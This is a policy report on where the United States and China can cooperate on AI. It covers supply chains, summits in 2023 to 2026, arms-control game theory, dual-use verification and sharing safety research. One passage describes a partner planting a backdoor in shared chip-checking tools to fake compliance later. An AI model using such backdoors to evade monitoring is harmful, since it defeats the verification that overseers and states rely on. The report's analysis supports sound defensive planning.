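# Where states can cooperate on AI and where they are likely to clash

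## The states, technologies and kinds of agreement involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a speech, writing a computer program or spotting a tank in a satellite photograph. It is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and governments see it as a source of wealth, military strength and danger. The United States and China are rivals, and both are well ahead of all other countries in AI. In 2026 their leaders discussed AI at a series of summits, while US officials continued to restrict the chips that Chinese companies could buy.

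Whether rival states can agree on AI depends a good deal on what the agreement covers. A government gives up much less by sharing methods for testing AI systems than by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. Comparing such cases requires some knowledge of which states have which technologies and of the kinds of agreement that states make.

### The parts of an AI system and who holds them

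The core of a modern AI system is a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers (called parameters or weights) that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers start with arbitrary values for these numbers, feed the model huge quantities of text, images or code, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Training the largest models takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips, which companies keep in data centres. Running the finished model for customers takes more chips. This processing power is called compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and few companies have the compute to train one.

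A country that wants to build frontier models needs chips, data centres, data, and researchers who know how to train them. No country has the whole supply chain within its own borders.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford University's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and the Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share. Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and in 2025 it also began production in the United States. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

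China's position in the supply chain is strongest at the start, in minerals. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and many other products. It has also placed export controls on them, which are legal rules that ban the sale of a product abroad or require a license for it. The United States has export controls on its best AI chips. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) that China had committed to effectively eliminate the mineral controls. Half a year later, the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported that the White House was still listing yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium as examples of materials in short supply, and that the two governments had reached no specific agreement on them.

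The American lead is widest in data centres. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A count of buildings is a crude measure, since one site may hold a hundred times as many chips as another. A better measure is the performance of GPU clusters, groups of AI chips wired to work together. In *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world total in May 2025 and China had 15%. These shares may have changed since, because global AI compute has been growing more than threefold each year.

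Private companies own most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* shows that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If an American president promised to limit compute, the promise would apply mainly to machines owned by a handful of companies.

Data and researchers are harder to assign to one country. Much training data comes from the public internet, which developers anywhere can copy. Researchers move between countries and work together across borders. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese scientists collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. Its example from industry is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that the American company set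 up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field.

American and Chinese models are much closer in quality than the gap in hardware would suggest. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford figures showing that American companies released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking in which users compare the answers of different models. Arena measures what users prefer, so it may well understate differences on harder work. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also said in January 2026 that the leading Chinese models were only months behind.

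Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The Fudan researchers argue that developers around the world increasingly build on these models because they perform well at little or no cost, and that Chinese software tools and cloud services may spread with them. American companies mostly keep their frontier models on their own servers and sell access. This difference matters for any agreement about who may use a model, because no government can recall weights once a company has published them.

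### Middle powers and the United Nations

Cooperation and conflict over AI also involve middle powers, states that lack the weight of the United States or China but can still affect what happens. Some of them, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, hold a part of the AI supply chain that nobody else can replace. Others have influence as hosts. Britain, South Korea and France each convened an international summit on AI between 2023 and 2025.

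The AI Seoul Summit produced the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed it. The signatories included the United States, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not China.

Many of these governments would like to depend less on the two leaders. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of "sovereign AI" strategies, under which states invest in their own infrastructure, data, talent and models. It also notes that advanced models and large-scale compute remain concentrated in a small number of countries, so most states' ambitions exceed their means. Middle powers can still exert influence by refusing to sell key equipment, offering land and electricity for data centres, or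 setting conditions for companies that want access to their markets.

The United Nations (UN) is the one forum in which nearly every state has a seat. In 2024 its General Assembly passed a resolution on AI for sustainable development. Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) praised the resolution in their declaration and welcomed the talks on a Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted that September. In 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. None of these measures is binding, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN can give smaller states a voice and shared evidence, but it cannot impose limits on either of the two leading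 AI powers.

### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

People often use "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation" interchangeably, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on definitions either. This report uses theirs because they are simple. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on common goals and then pursue them separately. Collaboration means that they do the work jointly. Cooperation covers both.

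The paper gives the Seoul Ministerial Statement as an example of coordination. The ministers declared a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, and each government then decided for itself whether and how to act on it. The paper's example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that examine models for dangerous abilities. Staff from both governments worked together on the same project.

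Some documents combine a joint declaration with plans for joint work. In the Seoul statement, the ministers also said they planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. It seems fair to call this coordination until the joint work begins. The distinction still matters because joint work usually gives each side a closer look at the other's people and methods than a joint declaration does, and between rivals this access can be the main obstacle.

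Experts from different countries also cooperate through track-two dialogues, in which they talk without representing their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have issued several consensus statements, are one example. The experts can explore ideas that are still too politically risky for any official to propose, but they cannot commit a state to anything.

### From a shared statement to a treaty with inspections

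Agreements between states also differ in how tightly they bind, and the tighter ones generally require a government to give up more of its freedom or its secrecy.

The least demanding kind of agreement is a shared statement. At a summit in Britain in 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI alongside the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries, as The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) recounts. The declaration required little of its signatories, and nobody checks what they have done since. A statement can still be useful because it gives officials an agreed text to cite when they want to go further.

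The next kind of agreement sets up a hotline, a direct line for use in an emergency. A hotline is a typical confidence-building measure, meaning a modest step that makes states less likely to misread each other but doesn't limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Each side agrees to keep the line open and, at most, to send a warning through it, so it can keep most of its secrets.

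A standard is a written technical specification, for instance of how to test a model before release. Standards are often voluntary, but companies tend to follow them once customers or regulators ask them to. Complying costs money and may require changes to a product. Outsiders can often check compliance by examining the product, without having to negotiate access to laboratories.

In an export regime, supplier countries agree to control the sale of a shared list of goods. About forty states do this for conventional arms and dual-use technology through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996. Members give up some sales and some independence in trade policy. Export regimes fit awkwardly on a scale of cooperation, because the suppliers cooperate to deny something to others. China is outside the arrangement and sees what American and Dutch officials would call cooperation on chip controls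 as hostility.

The strongest kind of agreement is a treaty with inspections, and none exists for AI. Such a treaty combines binding obligations with verification, which means checking that a party does what it agreed to do or, for AI, that a claim about a system is true. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors into their bases. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, does not limit weapons, but it shows how much detail inspection requires. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, the observed country may search the visiting aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolution, or may supply its own aircraft instead. Even so, the United States left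 the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

The ladder ranks agreements by how binding they are, not by how much good they do. A hotline that officials answer may prevent more harm than a treaty that collapses. States can also skip rungs, and close partners can do a great deal of joint work on the lower ones. The American and British institutes, for example, tested models together without a treaty.

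### AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

The main events, in order:

- **November 2023:** China and the United States both sign the Bletchley Declaration.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **May 2026:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) records.
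- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Washington on a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.
- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, by the American account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
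- **14–15 December 2026:** the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami, where officials expect a fourth Trump-Xi meeting.

The Geneva talks were an early sign of the difficulty. Both governments sent officials from several ministries, and both called the exchange constructive. The US side raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, according to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. The two governments never scheduled a second round after Trump took office in 2025, and the Fudan researchers describe the dialogue as stalled until the Beijing visit.

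Meetings since then have been unusually frequent. In May 2026, *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the visit was likely the first of four meetings that year, and the next two took place as predicted. The Trump administration now prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to it. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but official statements that use the term may also cover less capable systems.

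On 5 December Trump said that Xi would come to the G20, the Russian news agency Interfax reported in *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Talks on AI will have to share time there with trade, because the two presidents still have to complete tariff cuts and settle the future of their trade war truce.

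## What makes cooperation between rivals hold or break down

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. Any deal between Trump and Xi will last only while both governments prefer keeping it to breaking it. Political scientists call this lack of any authority above states "anarchy", and they have argued for decades about how much cooperation it allows. Much of their theory comes from the study of arms control, meaning agreements to limit weapons, and much of it starts from a simple game.

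### A repeated game with slow detection

Suppose two states have agreed not to build some weapon, and each can either comply or cheat in secret. If both comply, each gets a reward, R. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets a larger payoff, T (for temptation), and the victim gets the worst payoff, S. If both cheat, each gets P. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs rank T > R > P > S. If the states face this choice only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both therefore cheat and get P, although both would have preferred R.

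Rivals usually deal with each other many times, so a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) examines how this reciprocity can sustain cooperation, and how much that depends on whether states can tell compliance from cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) adds a detection lag, the time before the other side can notice a violation and respond. Without a lag, cheating would bring no short-term gain, and enforcement would not be a problem.

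A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a delay in detecting cheating affects cooperation. In each round, a state gets R = 3 if both cooperate, T = 5 if it cheats an honest partner, and P = 1 if both cheat. The payoff for being cheated, S, isn't needed because the question is whether a state would cheat an honest partner. Each state values a payoff in the next round at d = 0.8 times the same payoff now. The other side discovers cheating after k rounds, and both states get P in every round after that. Inspections expose secrets, which reduces each side's payoff by m per round for as long as the deal stands.

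An honest state gets R − m in every round. Since 1 + d + d² and so on adds up to 1/(1 − d), its total is:

(R − m) / (1 − d)

A cheat gets T − m for k rounds and P in every round after that, which comes to:

[(T − m)(1 − d^k) + P × d^k] / (1 − d)

The deal holds if honesty pays at least as well as cheating. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) and collecting the terms in d^k gives the condition:

d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − m − P)

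The left side shrinks as detection gets slower. The right side grows with the temptation to cheat and with m, because a state loses less when a deal that exposes its secrets collapses. When m is zero, the inequality is the round-by-round version of a condition that Fearon derives for continuous time.

| Inspection | k | m | d^k | d^k needed | Total for complying | Total for cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
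| None | 4 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 15 | 16.8 | Fails |
| Light | 2 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 12.5 | 11.3 | Holds |
| Full | 1 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 6 | 7.2 | Fails |

With no inspection, a state that cheats gets the high payoff for four rounds, and the punishment comes too late to outweigh that gain. Light inspection halves the time it takes to catch cheating and lowers the deal's value only modestly. Full inspection catches cheating after one round, but it exposes so much that the deal is hardly worth keeping. Both states would still want a deal with full inspection, since each would get 6 if both kept it, compared with 5 under no deal, but neither could rely on the other to keep it.

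The illustration assumes that a state punishes cheating as soon as it finds it. But the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). If that is right, k has to include the time a government takes to act after it detects a violation. With light inspection, two extra rounds would be enough to make the deal fail, because cheating would bring 15.3 and complying would still bring only 12.5.

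Patience makes a deal easier to keep, because patient states give more weight to future losses. But Fearon shows that it can also make a deal harder to reach. Two states must first choose a deal, and they usually want different ones. Fearon models this choice as a contest of endurance between two possible deals, each of which favours one side. The longer the states expect to live with the result, the more each can gain by holding out for better terms. Real negotiators can often find a compromise, so delays may be less severe in practice.

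Fearon points out that states have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they could not enforce. Where governments bargain hard over terms, then, they probably think a deal could last. Cooperation may be harder in areas where they are not negotiating at all.

### What inspectors see besides weapons

In the illustration, exposure lowers both sides' payoffs each round. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) treats it more realistically, as a military danger. Coe and Vaynman ask why states spend so much on arms, about 2.2% of world output in 2016, when an agreed limit could preserve the same balance of power for less money. They argue that fear of secret cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

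In the model, one state might arm and a rival watches it. In each round, the rival can start a costly conflict, such as a war, sanctions or an arms race, or offer to settle their dispute. The first state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in a new weapon. An investment succeeds only with some probability, so the state may have to keep trying. Under a deal, the first state refrains from arming and the rival offers it better terms in return.

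In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the watching state relies on its own spies and satellites. With the symbols simplified, such a deal is possible if:

d × [p + q(1 − p)] × V ≥ d × p × G − c

Here p is the chance that one round of investment produces the weapon, c is the cost of that investment, and G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment. The right side is therefore the expected profit from cheating. V is the surplus that the deal creates compared with punishment, and q is the chance that the rival detects an investment that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the expected loss, since the cheating state forfeits the benefits of the deal if the investment produces the weapon or if the rival catches the attempt. Monitoring has to be good enough to satisfy this condition, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

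If spies and satellites cannot monitor compliance well enough, the states need an open deal, with inspectors, overflights or shared data. Such a deal must also meet a security requirement. What inspectors see may help their government win a war or an arms race, so the inspecting state may be tempted to break the deal and attack. The inspected state can refuse further monitoring and start arming. The deal is viable only if the combined gains from these two moves do not exceed the total value of keeping it.

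States therefore need enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it exposes too many secrets. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, no deal is possible if no level of monitoring meets both conditions. In the model, if inspections exposed only violations, states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

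Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the international inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security.

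Captured tapes support this reading. On them, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman go further, concluding that there would have been no war without the trade-off. That is harder to establish because the United States had been trying to remove Saddam for years.

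The period between the world wars offers a cleaner comparison, because the same governments succeeded in limiting one kind of weapon and failed with others. In the Washington and London naval treaties, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new one. The powers failed to limit air forces. A factory that made commercial aircraft could switch quickly to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance.

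Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly out of embarrassment. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections can expose weakness as well as strength, so a government may fear what its allies would learn as much as what its enemies would.

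Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Satellites eventually let the superpowers limit some missiles without inspectors, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty became possible only after negotiators devised narrower inspections than Washington first proposed. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which suggests the trade-off is important. But this doesn't show how often the trade-off decided the outcome, because the governments had other reasons to distrust each other.

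Some circumstances ease the trade-off. Better sensors can replace inspectors. A neutral third party can inspect and report only whether a state is complying, although both sides have to trust that it is impartial and that no spy has joined it. Open societies are also easier to watch from outside, so Coe and Vaynman expect pairs of open states to reach agreements more often. Agreement is harder for the United States and China because outsiders can learn far more from American newspapers, courts and company filings than from Chinese ones. Inspections would therefore tend to reveal more new information about China.

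### Telling military from civilian technology

The contrast between battleships and aircraft suggests that the trade-off affects some technologies more than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine which ones it affects most. They observe that almost every technology is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. They focus on two properties that vary between technologies.

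One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions differ in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A warship has heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carries, but a germ grown for vaccine research may be identical to one grown for a weapon. States have to inspect more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

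The other property is integration, the range of tasks for which armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It affects how much inspectors will see beyond what they came to check. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of a ban on armed drones. To check it, inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories, where they might learn how a company builds its batteries and motors, and how many military drones the country could produce in wartime. Nuclear plants, by contrast, are mostly separate from other activities, so a visit to one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

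The two properties together give four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Technology poses few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Inspections would expose a lot, but states can manage with few or none (warships, tanks) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can usually bear them (nuclear and chemical technology) | States need intrusive inspections and cannot bear them (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970) |

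Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the dead zone. To test their theory, they listed 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. Some technologies changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes. For each episode, they examined whether states had reached an agreement and what monitoring it included. By their ratings, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it.

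This record is impressive, but Vaynman and Volpe classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and only five episodes are in the dead zone. One of the five concerns motor vehicles, which states may never have wanted to limit. Another is biological technology since 1953, where states did agree to the Biological Weapons Convention, but without any means of verification. The theory is consistent with states signing agreements in the dead zone, but it implies that they will struggle to verify compliance.

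The history of space weapons is better evidence than the totals because the rivals stayed the same while the technology changed. In the 1960s, military and civilian satellites looked and behaved differently, and the superpowers agreed in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 to keep strategic weapons out of orbit. American officials thought they could verify compliance with their own intelligence. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and satellites served both ordinary military forces and commercial customers.

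Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian but had trouble proving harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the information disclosed by inspections might create an unacceptable risk. In June 1979, while the satellite talks were stalling, the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles, which were by then easy to tell from civilian rockets. Worsening relations between the superpowers therefore can't fully explain why the satellite talks failed.

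Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military AI system may run on much the same code as a civilian one, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings to tell what it was for. Because armed forces and companies are adopting AI for so many purposes, this access could also expose a lot of other information. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will face insurmountable challenges, even if states agree on what to limit.

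That forecast goes beyond their data. AI is not among the 24 technologies because the list covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and leaves out technologies that only improve their performance. The forecast also treats AI as one thing, although data centres, trained models and drones that pick their own targets differ in how easily outsiders can identify them and how much an inspection would reveal. Finally, the argument concerns limits on military capabilities, so it hardly applies to hotlines or shared testing methods, which limit nothing.

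For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. A state would promise not to do certain things, and others would watch for the effects of a violation, without needing to know what equipment it owned. But they could respond only after the damage was done. Some behaviour also can't be seen from outside. Under the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, for example, a foreign government would find it very hard to tell whether a human had been involved in a decision.

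Coe and Vaynman mention the more drastic option of restricting the civilian technology too. Between the wars, the great powers could in principle have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, and used spies to check compliance, but the ban would have done enormous damage to their economies. Likewise, the limits on AI that are easiest to verify may be the ones that give up the most civilian benefit.

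### Who gains more

Realists, who put the struggle for power at the centre of world politics, think that rival states care about each other's payoffs as well as their own. Grieco (1988) makes this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, against liberal scholars who held that institutions could overcome the fear of cheating. A state might be certain that its partner will comply and still refuse a profitable deal, because the partner would profit more and could later use that advantage against it. Such a state is concerned with relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its partner.

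A simple formula captures the idea:

utility = own gain − w × rival's gain

The weight w measures how much a state minds its rival's gains. At w = 0 it doesn't mind them, and at w = 1 it minds them as much as it values equal gains of its own. Suppose a chip sale is worth 2 to the seller's country and 6 to the buyer's. The seller's utility is 2 − 6w, which turns negative once w exceeds 1/3. A shared safety technique worth 3 to each side gives each a utility of 3 − 3w, which stays positive for any w below 1. As rivalry grows, the seller therefore loses its reason to make the sale before either side loses its reason to share the technique, even though the sale creates more total value (8 against 6).

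Scholars have long disputed how large w is likely to be. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argues that states' concern for relative gains comes from the constraints they face, so there is no need to assume that they also want to beat others for its own sake. In Powell's model, cooperation breaks down when the losses from fighting are low enough that a state might use its gains from cooperation to attack later. When those losses are too high for force to be a real option, the same states cooperate. This implies that w can differ between areas of AI even for the same two countries. It should be high for technology that quickly improves an army and low for a method of preventing accidents.

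Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied that relative gains can seriously hinder cooperation between two states but matter less as the number of competitors grows. A state that rejects a good deal to hold back one rival may fall behind all the others that keep trading. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to worry about relative gains.

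The two-state case seems to fit frontier models better, because the United States and China lead in developing them. Snidal's argument applies more to ordinary AI products, which many countries can make and sell.

States can also negotiate how to divide the gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2024) argues that the old debate is much less interesting once cooperation is treated as bargaining. If the chip buyer paid 2 more, each side would gain 4, and the seller would accept at any w below 1. But charging more may not make a seller feel safer if it fears the military use of its chips.

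Bargaining can also make the problem worse, because governments sometimes seek agreements to get ahead. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) lists advantage, disarmament and stability as the three main purposes of arms control, and shows how the Nixon administration combined them when it negotiated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A government that proposes limits on AI may therefore sincerely want to reduce a danger and also want to preserve its lead. Lopsided terms are risky even between states that ignore relative gains because, as Fearon shows, the side with the worse bargain has less to lose if the deal collapses and so is more tempted to cheat.

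### Five questions to ask of any area

These theories suggest five questions about any proposed agreement on AI, though some matter more than others in a given case. For example, two states can share a safety technique without being able to check on each other, as long as neither has anything to gain by cheating.

1. Is there a shared loss to avoid? Both governments have to believe that they would be worse off without the agreement, and a danger that only one of them takes seriously won't be enough.
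2. Who gains more? The answer depends on what each side could later do with its gains, especially in a war.
3. Can the other side see cheating in time? "In time" means early enough to respond before the cheat has secured a lasting advantage.
4. What does checking expose? The secrets at risk may be commercial or political, and they may have nothing to do with AI.
5. Can outsiders tell civilian and military use apart? If they can't, a state may have to choose between tolerating some cheating and giving up civilian uses that it values.

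## Safety research and model testing

AI safety researchers look for ways to stop AI systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because their operators lose control of them. Model testing, or evaluation, measures what a system can do and how it behaves, ideally before the public can use it. Both produce knowledge that states can share, and a state may have good reason to share it even with a rival, because a serious failure of a Chinese AI system could cause damage in the United States, and vice versa.

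The question about cheating matters least of the five here, because a government usually has its own reasons to use a safety technique it is given. The harder questions are who gains more and what the two sides would learn about each other.

### Locks for an enemy's weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from detonating it without the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, largely because it kept many weapons at bases in allied countries, where an unauthorised person might get hold of one. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because the locks would make it less likely that a rogue Soviet officer could start a war neither government wanted, without making Soviet weapons more powerful. So the United States shared basic designs with its main enemy. Bucknall and colleagues point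 out that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares this case with later ones. Ding argues that the complexity of a safety technology largely determines how a state can share it. With a simple device, a government can pass on the general idea and let the rival's engineers work out the details. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by doing the work and can't easily write down. Specialists from both sides have to spend time together to pass that on, and they may reveal weapons secrets in the process. Governments will rarely allow this unless the specialists already trust each other a good deal.

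Later attempts fit the argument fairly well. By the 1990s American locks were much more sophisticated, and fully explaining them could have revealed parts of a warhead's design. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in the technology, but the United States did not share it. Contacts between the two countries' laboratories broke down at the end of the decade amid American accusations of nuclear espionage.

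After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that militants might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. They helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not hand over the locks, because they worried about disclosing secrets and breaching the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

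The United States had more success with Russia. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of checking limits on testing. Weapons laboratories in the two countries then did many joint projects in the 1990s, and these relationships helped them exchange more complex safety technology.

There are too few cases to fully separate the effects of complexity from those of politics. The United States had other reasons to distrust China and Pakistan, and the espionage scandal might have stopped even a simple transfer. But hostility alone evidently doesn't rule out this kind of help, since the United States shared the early locks with the Soviet Union around the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when relations between them were about as bad as they ever got.

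### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks for a state that does AI safety research with a rival. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, which a state may dislike if it wanted the new capability to itself. It might help the rival in particular, through its results or through access to people and equipment. It might expose secrets, including ones that aren't about AI. For instance, to estimate how much AI-assisted hacking threatens a country's digital infrastructure, researchers would need to know where that infrastructure is weak. Finally, the rival might use the project for sabotage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both sides will use.

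They then apply these risks to four areas where cooperation has begun or has prominent advocates. The first is verification research, such as how to confirm how much compute a company used to train a model. This work is unlikely to improve anyone's AI much, because it mostly checks claims instead of discovering new abilities, and the parties can restrict it to facts they all know already. Hardware is more of a problem, because designing a checking device for chips may require detailed knowledge of them, and an inspector in a data centre might notice how the owner protects it. A partner could also plant a backdoor that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint work is especially useful here because neither government is likely to trust a checking tool that the other built alone.

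Protocols are written procedures, for example for assessing a model before release or deciding what counts as an AI incident. Cooperating on them carries little risk because they mostly record what all the parties already know, and writing them doesn't require access to anyone else's models. Even sensitive subjects may be manageable at the right level of detail. Companies have to keep their exact defences against the theft of model weights secret, but Bucknall and colleagues think countries could still agree on standards for protecting weights, as they have for cryptography while keeping their own implementations private. The remaining risk is mostly political, because governments and companies may push for procedures that favour themselves, as they sometimes do in formal standards bodies.

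Sharing infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers use, is riskier because so much of it is general-purpose. Partners could run safety experiments on a shared cluster of chips, but one of them could also use it to develop something harmful. Sharing also provides a partial safeguard, because each side has a better chance of noticing what the other is doing on the system.

To evaluate what a model can do, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the same techniques can improve it in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems. A test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress. Partners that test models jointly may each need privileged access to the other's systems.

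Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are the easier areas, though they do not advise against cooperating on the other two. By their own reasoning, the differences within each area look about as large as those between areas:

| Area | Easier to share | Harder to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Publicly developed tools for confirming an agreed claim | Devices whose design depends on details of a state's chips |
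| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed procedures for national security risks |
| Infrastructure | Software for running tests | A shared cluster of AI chips |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests for hacking ability, and ways to draw out peak performance |

These are qualitative judgements, and the paper deliberately leaves out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. That is a serious gap for a government deciding what to share, because what makes an exchange safe can also limit its benefit. Protocols, for example, are safe to share largely because they pass on little that is new. An exchange on testing for dangerous abilities would be riskier but might prevent far more harm. Of the two easier areas, verification research is probably the better choice because a treaty limiting AI would need it, but it loses most of that value if states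 never want such a treaty. None of the four areas covers how to make a model behave as its developers intend, which is the problem much safety research tries to solve.

### Safety methods that also make AI better

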